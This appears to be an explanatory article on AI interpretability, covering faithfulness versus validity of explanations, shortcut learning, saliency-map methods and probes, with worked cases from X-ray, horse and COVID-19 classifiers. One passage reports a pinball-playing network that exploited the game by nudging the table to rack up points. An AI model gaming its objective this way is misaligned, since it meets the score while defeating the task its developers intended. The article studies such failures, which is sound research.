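# Faithful explanations of invalid reasoning in AI interpretability

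## Two questions to ask of any explanation

Interpretability, or explainability, is the branch of AI research that studies how trained models arrive at their outputs. The field exists because nobody writes these models' rules by hand. Developers choose a general form for a program with thousands or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, then give it examples and run a training procedure that adjusts the weights until the outputs match the examples. A model trained to sort chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" ends up with some rule for sorting them, but its developers may not know what that rule is.

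A model's mechanism is the computation inside it that produces its output, and an explanation is any account of that mechanism. For an X-ray classifier, the explanation is often a heat map highlighting the parts of the image that most affected the output. For language models, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) studies highlighted input words, free-text rationales, and chains of thought, which are the intermediate text a model writes before its answer. Other researchers look inside the model, either by training a small classifier (a probe) to read some property from its activations or by isolating a subset of its components (a circuit) that they take to carry out a given task.

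We can ask whether an explanation describes the mechanism correctly (faithfulness). If it does, we can still ask whether the mechanism is a good way to do the task (validity). People often confuse the two questions, including people who publish on the subject.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), the usual starting point, defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg credit both terms to slightly earlier work, but argue that many authors blurred them and that this could do harm. In their example, a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but wrong about the model, the judge is worse off than with no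 explanation.

Extreme cases show the difference between faithfulness and plausibility. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) point out in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* that a printout of all a model's weights would be a perfectly faithful explanation but would convince nobody. One could also ask people which features they would use for the task and present their answers as an explanation of the model, which would be very plausible but have nothing to do with how the model works.

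Jacovi and Goldberg drew some rules for testing from this. People should not grade faithfulness by how good an explanation looks, since that measures plausibility. Nor should they test it against the correct answers to the task, because an explanation method has to work on a model's mistakes as well as its successes. The second rule implies that an explanation can be faithful even when the model's answer is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg also thought that all-or-nothing faithfulness was a "unicorn", and asked for a measure that comes in degrees.

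A 2026 definition supplies one. For Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, an explanation is faithful if someone who has read it can better foresee what the model will do with similar inputs. Their test goes like this. A language model gets a question, say whether a certain patient has heart disease, and gives an answer with an explanation. A second model, the predictor, then sees a slightly different patient and guesses what the first model will answer, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

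(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the score is 0.05 ÷ 0.20, or 25%. Across 18 models the scores ran from 11% to 37%, so the explanations carried information about the models but left out a good deal. Some were also misleading. GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a vehicle kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the vehicle go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the sexes were swapped.

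This test scores the predictor on whether it predicts the first model's answer, regardless of the patient's actual diagnosis. A model that is badly wrong about heart disease could therefore get full marks if it explained its reasoning accurately.

Researchers do not agree on a single measure of faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that standard tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Tests might conflict, for example, when a classifier outputs "pneumonia" if it finds either of two marks, an image contains both, and an explanation highlights only the first. Blanking out everything except the first mark leaves the output unchanged, which counts in the explanation's favour. Deleting only the first mark also leaves the output unchanged, which counts against it. These disputes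 are about how to compare an explanation with a model, and none of the tests checks the model against the facts about the disease.

### A classifier that reads a marker

An invented example shows why that omission matters. A hospital has 1,000 chest X-rays, 500 from patients with pneumonia and 500 from patients without. Technicians sometimes leave a small metal marker in the corner of the frame. Because of how the wards are organised, the marker appears on 475 of the pneumonia images and 25 of the others. Marker and disease are both present in 475 images and both absent in another 475, so they agree in 950 of the 1,000.

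A classifier trained on such images learns to predict pneumonia when the marker is present and no pneumonia when it is absent, using nothing else in the image. It gets 950 of the 1,000 right, so its reliability, the share of tested cases it classifies correctly, is 95%.

Now suppose someone explains the classifier exactly, with a heat map that puts all its weight on the marker and none on the lungs. This explanation passes any sensible check, since painting out the marker flips the output and altering the lungs doesn't change it. An observer who knows the rule can predict the classifier's output on every image, so the explanation gets a full score on the test that Mayne and colleagues propose.

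Then a second hospital installs the classifier. There the technicians place markers without regard to diagnosis, and again half the patients are sick. Say the marker appears on a share *p* of the images. The classifier correctly flags a share *p* of the sick half and correctly clears a share 1 − *p* of the healthy half, so its accuracy is

0.5 × *p* + 0.5 × (1 − *p*) = 0.5

whatever *p* may be. It gets about 500 of 1,000 right, as a coin would. The heat map is as faithful as it ever was, because the mechanism has not changed.

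The classifier's accuracy depends on the assumption that half the patients are sick. Suppose instead that only 10% are sick and the marker appears, independently, on 10% of the images. Accuracy is then 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82%, but the classifier finds only one in ten of the sick patients. A program that always output "no pneumonia" would be more accurate, at 90%.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe one such case, in which a pneumonia classifier did well on scans from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions on that hospital's pneumonia rate. Classifiers for COVID-19 later had the same flaw. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque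 Scientific Models*, argue that a high score and a faithful explanation do not, in general, guarantee a valid mechanism.

### Validity needs a standard

Most people will agree that something is wrong with the marker rule, but what is wrong depends on what one wanted from the classifier. A mechanism is valid if it tracks what it should. Judging that requires a standard, which is a claim about the task or the world that comes from outside both the mechanism and its explanation. At least three kinds of standard are in common use, and the marker rule does better under some than under others.

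One standard is logical validity, which means that the conclusion follows from the premises. The marker rule can be written as a valid argument: every patient whose image has a marker has pneumonia; this image has a marker; so this patient has pneumonia. The first premise is false, but logical validity doesn't depend on whether the premises are true. This standard suits proofs and sums, where the task is to get each step right, but it is poorly suited to judging X-ray diagnoses.

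Another standard is relevance, which requires that the feature a model uses bear on the target. The marker rule fails because a piece of metal in the corner has no bearing on pneumonia, unlike clouding in the lungs. Applying this standard requires some medical knowledge, which studying the classifier can't provide, and a decision about what the task is. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) discusses a photograph of an angler holding up a catch, which a well-known image collection labels "tench", a kind of fish. Only the fish counts as relevant, because the list of permitted labels includes "tench" but not "angler".

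One can also ask whether the rule holds on new inputs. The answer depends on which inputs one means. The marker rule should score about 95% again on next month's images from the first hospital, if the wards stay as they are, but it is worthless on the second hospital's images. No rule holds on every conceivable set of inputs, so one has to name the set before applying this standard. Bell and Wang find that researchers seldom name it.

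Whether an explanation is relevant and whether it holds on new inputs are separate questions. The height of the tides is correlated with the brightness of the night because the phase of the moon affects both, but neither causes the other. A program that predicted tides from brightness would still do reasonably well, and would continue to do so on future nights. Someone who only wants a working forecast may accept that program, but anyone who requires a causal link will reject it.

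The same article shows how much the choice of standard varies in practice. It reviews 287 machine-learning papers on "spurious" correlations, the ones a model ought not to use. In 44% of them, the objection was that the correlation fails to generalise; in 36%, that it is irrelevant to the task; in 28%, that it is socially or ethically harmful; and in 18%, that the model does not work as a human would. Some papers gave several grounds. Only 4% used the causal definition from statistics. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is in the eye of the beholder. That is true of the choice of standard, but not of whether a model meets it. Once a hospital has said that the classifier must work on its own patients, the 50% is not a matter of opinion.

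### Four combinations

Faithfulness compares an explanation with a mechanism, and validity compares a mechanism with a standard, so either can hold without the other. The invented cases below use relevance as the standard. They all concern one patient with pneumonia, whose X-ray shows both clouded lungs and a marker.

| | Valid mechanism | Invalid mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful explanation** | The classifier uses the clouding. The heat map highlights the clouding. | The classifier uses the marker. The heat map highlights the marker. |
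| **Unfaithful explanation** | The classifier uses the clouding. The heat map highlights the marker. | The classifier uses the marker. The heat map highlights the clouding. |

In all four cells the output is "pneumonia", which is correct, so a doctor cannot tell from the output alone which cell the classifier is in.

A heat map that highlights the marker may accurately describe a bad mechanism or misdescribe a good one. Lyu and colleagues make this point about a program that judges whether a review is positive. If the explanation gives most weight to words like "the" and "a", either the program relies on them or the explanation is wrong. A map that highlights the lungs is ambiguous in the same way, and it is more dangerous because it gives nobody a reason to look further. Only a separate test of faithfulness can distinguish the two cases. If a map that highlights the marker passes that test,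 the hospital at least knows that the system it bought relies on the marker.

### Shortcuts

The marker is a shortcut, meaning a feature or rule that gives correct outputs on the available data but isn't what the task is about. Researchers had already described the phenomenon under names such as "dataset bias" and the "Clever Hans effect" before Geirhos and colleagues grouped the scattered cases as shortcut learning in 2020. In one of these cases, rats seemed to tell colours apart in a maze despite their poor colour vision, but they were smelling the paint.

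The main illustration is a toy example in which researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the shapes appeared elsewhere it did no better than chance, because it had learned the positions. At least three rules fitted the training pictures: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Nothing in the pictures showed that the researchers intended the network to use shape.

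Training reduces error, so a network can learn any feature that helps to do that, whether or not it belongs to the intended rule. *Invisible Shortcuts* notes, in its 2026 review of earlier work, that networks even favour simple features over more informative ones that are harder to learn. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, observed this in a network trained on coloured handwritten digits. The network learned the colour, which was the shortcut, early in training, and the digit became dominant only later.

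Researchers still haven't agreed on a formal definition of a shortcut. Li and colleagues count three lines of work, which define it as a feature that fails when the data change, one with no causal link to the answer, or one that tiny deliberate alterations can disrupt. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a definition that fits the marker well. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part, and defines shortcut learning as reliance on the spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the target that the core part lacks, but it carries no such information once the model is in use.

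Larger models still have this problem. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes training an agent, a model that can use outside tools, to answer factual questions with a web search. Over 30 training steps, its accuracy rose from about 45% to about 75%, but it also learned to associate an irrelevant cue with searching, and the association carried over to mathematics questions. A second agent made little progress with a programming tool and formed no such association. Two tools are limited evidence, but they suggest that a model can learn a shortcut while it gains real skill, so rising scores don't show that it has avoided shortcuts.

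### Why "faithful" sounds like "sound"

Language models can take shortcuts in their written reasoning too. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) defines shortcut reasoning as exploiting a hint or loophole instead of "faithfully performing step-by-step reasoning". Here "faithfully" describes the reasoning and means something like "properly". Jacovi and Goldberg apply the term to explanations, and in their sense a model that exploits a hint and reports doing so has given a faithful explanation.

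Both uses are well established. Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, used "faithful" for a process whose causal structure mirrors the logical structure of the problem. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) requires a faithful thinking process to be both procedurally correct and causally tied to the answer. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, tie faithfulness most closely to correctness. They trained small models on sums in which numbers wrap around at 97, and under their first definition the reasoning is faithful only if the intermediate step and the answer are both correct.

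One of their problems is 2 × 9 − 19. The correct step is 18 − 19, and the answer, −1, wraps around to 96. Suppose a model writes 17 − 19 and then computes 95 from what it wrote. It has made a mistake in multiplication, and its written step shows where the 95 came from. This is unfaithful by the definition Wang and colleagues start with, but a faithful account of a wrong calculation by Jacovi and Goldberg's. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) seems to draw on both definitions. It lists soundness, meaning correct reasoning, among four criteria for a faithful chain of thought, but adds that soundness is not strictly required because a model can itself reason incorrectly. It then calls the four criteria jointly necessary, which is hard to reconcile with that exception.

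Ordinary language makes the two questions easier to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, which are the ones a person acts on. English uses "reason" for both. "The reason it said pneumonia is the marker" describes where an output came from, but a listener can easily take "reason" to mean "good reason". Writers on AI have tried to avoid this confusion by reserving "justification" for normative reasons. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a justification explains why a decision is good and need not describe how the model made it. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports a similar distinction between how a system arrived at a prediction and why anyone should believe it. The word "faithful" adds to the confusion because it is a compliment to the explanation,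 and readers extend some of that praise to the model.

In an experiment on written reasoning, knowing that a model's answers followed from its stated reasoning gave almost no indication of whether those answers were right. *RFEval* (2026) gave models a passage of reasoning that argued for a wrong answer and checked whether their answers followed from it. Models that followed the passage to the wrong answer were "faithfully wrong". Across pairs of models and tasks, the correlation between accuracy and faithfulness was 0.09 (95% interval −0.14 to 0.31), after adjusting for differences between models and between tasks.

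## Saliency maps that correctly pointed to the wrong feature

The heat map for the invented X-ray classifier was perfect by assumption. Real heat maps, also called saliency maps, come from feature attribution methods, which score each part of an input, such as each pixel in an image, by how much it mattered to the output. Researchers have used these maps to find some of the best-known shortcuts in machine learning. They also had to check that the model used the highlighted feature, and they had to know enough about the subject, such as horses or hospitals, to see that it shouldn't.

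### From pixels to a heat map

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers, x₁, x₂ and so on, that give the brightness of each pixel. The classifier turns the list into a score f(x) for some class, such as "pneumonia". The simplest attribution is the input gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes as one pixel gets slightly brighter and the others stay as they are:

gradientᵢ = ∂f(x) / ∂xᵢ

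Software computes this for all the pixels in one backward pass through the network. It then usually drops the minus signs and colours each pixel by the size of its number to make the heat map.

Gradients only measure how the score responds to tiny changes, so a heat map based on them can miss a feature the classifier uses. Suppose a classifier's score depends only on the brightness of the marker, m, which runs from 0 (no marker) to 1 (a bright one). The score is 2m until it reaches its maximum of 1 at m = 0.5. On an image with a bright marker, dimming the marker slightly doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero and the heat map is blank at the marker, even though it is the only part of the image the classifier uses.

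Integrated gradients, a popular alternative, gets round this by starting from a baseline image b, often all black, and adding up the gradients as the real image gradually fades in:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

Here α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the real image). In the example, the gradient for the marker is 2 over the first half of the fade and 0 over the second half, so the marker gets an attribution of 1 × (2 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1 and everything else gets 0. The attributions add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's, which is also 1. This property, called completeness, is a large part of the method's appeal.

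### Deleting and keeping the highlighted features

The obvious way to test a heat map is to tamper with the parts it highlights and see what the model does. Shanklin and colleagues set out three common versions of this test. Write s(x) for the score that the model gives to the class it chose, and R for the highlighted features. Then

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R deleted)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

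A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, because deleting what the model relies on should lower the score and keeping it should preserve the score. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because it measures how much the score drops, so a lower value is better.

The remaining test, infidelity, uses the attribution numbers themselves. If someone changes the input by subtracting I, the attributions φ predict that the score will drop by φ · I, meaning each attribution times the change in its feature, summed. Infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction over many changes:

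infidelity = average of (φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Shanklin and colleagues give a small example in which each of the three criteria ranks a different explanation first. A model has four features and a score of 20 when all of them are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 points respectively. Three explanations give the features different attributions, and each highlights its top two.

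| Explanation | Attributions | Highlighted | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Explanation A exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, so its infidelity is zero. But the model's features work in combination, and the two that A highlights contribute only 1 point out of 20 when all the others are removed. The two results differ because the criteria test different claims about the model. Shanklin and colleagues argue that anyone choosing a criterion must justify the choice by the explanation's purpose.

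Deletion can also mislead, because an X-ray with a black rectangle in the corner may be unlike any image in the training data, and the score may drop for that reason alone. Researchers therefore need a control, such as deleting other patches of the same size.

### What an attribution cannot settle

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large family of methods, you can't infer from a heat map that the model is sensitive to the bright parts or insensitive to the dark ones. Most people who look at a heat map want to draw both conclusions.

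The family consists of methods that are both complete, in the sense above, and linear. Linearity means that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would have got by itself. Integrated gradients qualifies, and so does SHAP, a widely used method that averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of the other features.

The theorem treats reading an attribution as a diagnostic test. Someone sees the attribution for a feature and has to say whether the model's output responds to changes in that feature near the given input. Sensitivity is the chance of catching a model that does respond, and specificity is the chance of clearing a model that doesn't, both taken in the worst case over all the models that might be in use. For any rule that relies on the attribution alone,

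specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5 each, so it reaches this limit. No way of reading the attribution is guaranteed to do better.

The case of one feature and one baseline shows why. Completeness then requires the attribution to equal f(x) − f(b), which depends only on the model's scores at those two points. Neural networks are flexible enough to be flat around x and still give the feature a large attribution, because the score at the baseline is different, or to be steep around x and give it an attribution of zero, because the two scores are the same.

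The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that heat maps are usually wrong. There are also exceptions to it: every common method gets linear models right, and the plain gradient is reliable for small enough changes. Extra knowledge about the model or the data might also help. To find out whether it does in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and compared the attributions with what the networks did when a feature changed. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing almost everywhere. Gradients and similar local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did on images. I put less weight on the image result than on the others because its "features" were single pixels and people read heat maps by region, though the theorem also extends to groups of pixels.

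Their alternative is to change the feature and run the model again, many times. Suppose a model's output never moves more than its input does, and the goal is to detect any output change above 1% when a feature moves by up to 5%. By their formula, five runs detect such a change with probability 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, and never raise a false alarm. The number of runs needed grows quickly with the number of features. For a watermark ten pixels in size, it takes roughly 20,000 runs to get above 90%. In the cases that follow, the researchers also changed a feature, but they used a heat map to guess which one, which took much less computation.

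### A horse classifier and a copyright tag

The name "Clever Hans" comes from a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading his questioners' facial expressions and could not answer when he couldn't see a face.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found something similar in a classifier for pictures of horses. They compared a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of image recogniser, with a deep neural network on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both systems were highly accurate.

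To get heat maps they used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the output score and hands it back through the model one layer at a time. Each unit divides its share, R, among the units that fed into it, in proportion to how much each contributed (z):

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

If a unit has 6 points of relevance and received contributions of 2 and 1 from two units below it, those two units get 4 and 2 points. At the bottom layer, the points go to pixels.

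The neural network's points landed on the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's landed mostly on a small copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag, and it hardly ever appeared on other pictures. Nobody had noticed this, although the whole field was using the collection. The test pictures came from the same collection, so the tag was as useful there as in training, and the accuracy figures did not reveal the problem.

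Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly lowered the Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" but barely changed the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's output from "car" to "horse". These results are much stronger evidence than the heat map that the classifier was using the tag. They agree with the heat map, so the map was faithful on this point.

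None of this shows that using the tag is a mistake. Lapuschkin and colleagues grant that linking horses with tags is entirely valid within this dataset. Using the tag is wrong because a photographer's copyright notice has nothing to do with what is in the photograph, which is common knowledge but isn't in the dataset.

In another of their examples, a network got superhuman scores in a video pinball game, but its heat maps did not highlight the flippers. It had learned to nudge the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a high-scoring switch indefinitely. This strategy is excellent for scoring points in that game, but on a physical machine a few strong nudges would end the ball. The heat map is the same whichever standard is used, but whether the mechanism is valid depends on whether the goal was a high score or skill at pinball.

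The neural network that passed the horse test also relied on a shortcut. Thousands of heat maps are too many to inspect by eye, so the team wrote a program to group those with similar patterns. For the Fisher vector classifier's horses, it found four groups: horse and rider, tags in upright pictures, tags in wide pictures, and wooden hurdles and other riding equipment. For the neural network's aeroplanes, it found a group whose heat maps highlighted the padding, the strips that software adds to the edges of a picture to make it square. The padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, and changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had already inspected heat maps for all 20 categories by eye and missed this, perhaps because a highlighted patch of blue beside an aeroplane looks like sky.

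### COVID-19 classifiers and the letters on the film

In 2020, many groups announced classifiers for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such classifiers from the published methods and audited them.

The recipes had an obvious weakness, which was that the images with and without COVID-19 came from different sources. The COVID-19 images came from a public collection of 408 X-rays taken from scientific publications and assorted websites, while the others came from a set of 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two collections therefore also distinguished the images with COVID-19 from those without it.

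The classifiers did very well on new images from the same two sources, but they lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals in and around Valencia in Spain. DeGrave and colleagues checked some innocent explanations for the drop. Simpler models did no better, so the network's complexity did not seem to be the cause. "COVID-19" may have meant something different in the Spanish data, where many labels came from laboratory tests, but the gap remained when they counted only patients whose X-rays showed signs of the disease, according to a radiologist. They also trained classifiers on the Spanish images, where the sick and healthy patients at least came from the same region. Those classifiers did well on new Spanish images but badly on images from the original two sources.

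A drop in performance suggests a shortcut but doesn't identify it. To identify the shortcut, the team used expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baseline images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted laterality markers (the letters that show which side of an X-ray is left or right), arrows, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Expected gradients is complete and linear, so the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to it, and the maps could not have identified the shortcut on their own.

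So the team swapped the letter markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without, then ran the classifier again. In the pair they report figures for, the log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the sick patient and rose by 13.85 for the healthy one. The odds themselves fell by a factor of about 280 and rose by a factor of about a million. To check whether any edit would have a similar effect, the team also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the sick patient's score as much as the marker did, and only four raised the healthy patient's score more.

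They also trained a separate pair of networks to redraw healthy X-rays so that they would pass for COVID-19 X-rays, and vice versa. The redrawn images had cloudier or clearer lungs, as a radiologist would hope, but often had different markers and borders too. The classifiers reliably assigned the redrawn images to the opposite class.

The researchers identified these features as spurious using two kinds of outside knowledge. First, radiologists know where to look for COVID-19 in a chest X-ray, and they don't look at the edges. Second, the researchers knew where the images came from and could see that the two sources used different styles of lettering. Someone with only the classifier and its heat maps would have had neither kind of knowledge.

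DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the classifiers' performance came from real signs of disease. This conclusion is rougher than the swap test result. The test showed that half of the performance vanished at the new hospitals, and they add to that an unmeasured amount from shortcuts that worked at both the old and new hospitals, such as how the patient was positioned. Even if real signs of disease contributed somewhat more than they conclude, hospitals should not use a classifier like this.

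### Why the location is not enough

The shortcuts in the horse and COVID-19 cases were easy to recognize once someone pointed them out, because a copyright tag or a letter in the corner is obviously the wrong thing to rely on. But a heat map shows only the location of what a model uses, and a model can use the relevant part of an image for a bad reason.

*Automatic COVID-19 Diagnosis Based on Chest Radiography and Deep Learning* (2021) reports an experiment in which researchers blacked out everything outside the lungs, including the markers, arrows and edges. The networks performed as well as before and were still biased towards recognising which dataset an image came from, so something inside the lungs was revealing the source.

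Image quality is one candidate. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes small networks, each built to detect one kind of shortcut. They could tell COVID-19 images from the others by sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a widely available collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections assembled by medical professionals. Because sharpness is a property of the whole image, including the lungs, a classifier that relied on it might well produce a heat map centred on the lungs. The map would be faithful, and a radiologist would probably approve of it. Testing whether the classifier relied on sharpness or disease would require varying them separately, for instance by blurring the sharper images until both groups matched.

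The same gap exists in tables of data, where the "location" is a column name. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, retell the case of a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were at risk of returning to hospital. It had learned to associate asthma with lower risk. Asthma is relevant to pneumonia, so it would not look suspicious on a list of important features. But asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Patients with asthma had done well in the data because they got better care from the start, and a hospital that used the model to decide who needed care could have taken that care away. A negative attribution for asthma would at least alert a doctor that something was wrong, but it would not explain the cause, which was how the hospital had treated those patients.

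The marker swap shows that the classifier responds to the letters, but even this test doesn't show which of their properties it uses. The two markers could differ in shape, brightness and position, and the swap changes any such differences all at once. This would matter to someone trying to repair the classifier, though it hardly matters for rejecting it.

### Correcting the map and correcting the model

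If a heat map shows that a model relies on the wrong region, a natural idea is to train the model until the map looks right. Ross and colleagues gave this idea its classic form. A person marks the parts of each training image that ought to be irrelevant, and training then minimises

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙ_d × ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where y is the correct label and ŷ is the model's probability for each class k on each image n. The middle term is new. It penalizes large gradients on pixels that the person marked as irrelevant, where A is 1 for those pixels and 0 elsewhere. The last term keeps the weights θ small, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each penalty counts. The method penalizes attention to the wrong region but doesn't restrict what else the model uses. Later methods also reward attention to the relevant region.

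Ross and colleagues ran one test on handwritten digits with a grey square in a corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images, compared with 96% on test images without squares. The problem was visible in gradient maps, and they report that the penalty overcame it. In a simpler test, where two rules worked equally well, the penalty switched the network from one rule to the other. With careful scheduling, this required markings on only 50 images.

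Ross and colleagues argue that constraining the explanations should change the classifier's behaviour if the explanations faithfully describe it. The classifier with a ceiling shows how that condition can fail. Its score might be flat both when there is no marker and when the marker is bright, with a jump somewhere in between. If every training image has either no marker or a bright one, the gradient at the marker is zero on all of them. The penalty is then zero too, even though the classifier still depends entirely on the marker.

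Nine years later, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, measured how often training of this kind changes the model and not just the saliency map. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and had networks classify the item. They added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a background that matched the item, or a tint over the whole image. In the strongest version, the shortcut agreed with the right answer 95% of the time. To check whether a network relied on the shortcut, they tested it on images where the shortcut was random.

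They compared two ways of using an outline of the clothing item. One way was to constrain the map, either by penalising attribution outside the outline or by rewarding a match between the map and the outline:

alignment loss = 1 − cosine similarity(map, outline)

The other was to change the training images. The more successful version added copies in which a uniform background replaced everything outside the outline, and trained the network to classify those too.

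Constraining the map worked as intended, raising the share of attribution inside the outline by up to 14 percentage points on average, but it raised accuracy on the images with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. Changing the training images moved the maps less but raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. If anything, these gains are overstated, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty by its accuracy on the same kind of test images.

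To check what the networks were using, the researchers also showed them the clothing without the shortcut and the shortcut without the clothing. The networks trained on altered images showed the clearest shift towards using the clothing, at least when the shortcut was a square or a strongly matched background. The tint was harder to deal with because cutting out the background does not remove it from the item. Sharpness in X-rays is hard for the same reason.

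In one setting, with the strong corner square and all the training methods combined, accuracy on random shortcuts rose, the network relied more on the clothing, and the maps shifted to the clothing. Yet the maps scored lower for faithfulness on a deletion test than they had before. Dembinsky and colleagues think the maps had changed more than the network had, so they now left out some of its remaining dependence on the square. Anyone who judged the training by how sensible the maps looked would have overestimated the repair. Some maps from untreated networks scored very well on the same test because those networks relied on the square and the maps pointed straight at it, so anyone who judged by faithfulness alone might have preferred a network with the shortcut.

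The shortcuts in these small artificial images are cleaner than those in a hospital, but the result fits the experience with COVID-19. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Janizek reports that changing the network's design had little effect, while collecting better data had a sizeable effect. He and DeGrave recommend that every hospital in a study supply images both with and without the disease, so that a hospital's style of marker no longer predicts the diagnosis. They don't think this is enough by itself, and also want hospitals to audit the models before using them anywhere new.

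## Probes that found a model tracking the wrong property

Heat maps can't show how a model interprets the parts of an input it relies on, so researchers often train a probe to read some property, such as whether a statement is true, from the model's internal activations. Such work has shown that language models judge arguments partly by whether the conclusion is believable. But a probe also learns from data, so it can pick up a shortcut that the model doesn't use. Much of the 2026 work on lie detection is about distinguishing a model's shortcuts from a probe's.

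### How to build a linear probe

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, often several thousand long, for every word or piece of a word. These numbers are the activations. To build a probe for truth, a researcher collects true and false statements, runs them through the model, and saves the activations from one layer at the last word of each statement. The researcher labels each list 1 for true or 0 for false, and then fits

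p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list with one weight per activation, and b is a single number. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and b, and converts the total into a probability p that the label is 1. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b to make the errors small on most of the statements, with the rest held out for testing. Fitting doesn't change the language model.

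The weights also define a direction in the space of possible activations. The further a statement's activations lie along it, the higher the probability the probe assigns to label 1. A simpler way to get such a direction is to subtract the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones.

Researchers often evaluate probes by AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen example labelled 1 higher than a randomly chosen example labelled 0. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. An AUROC near 0 means the probe ranks the examples almost perfectly backwards, which takes as much information as ranking them correctly.

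### What a high score leaves open

A probe's high score on held-out statements suggests that the property can be decoded from the activations. It doesn't show that the model uses the property or that the property is the right one to use, and each of these claims needs its own test.

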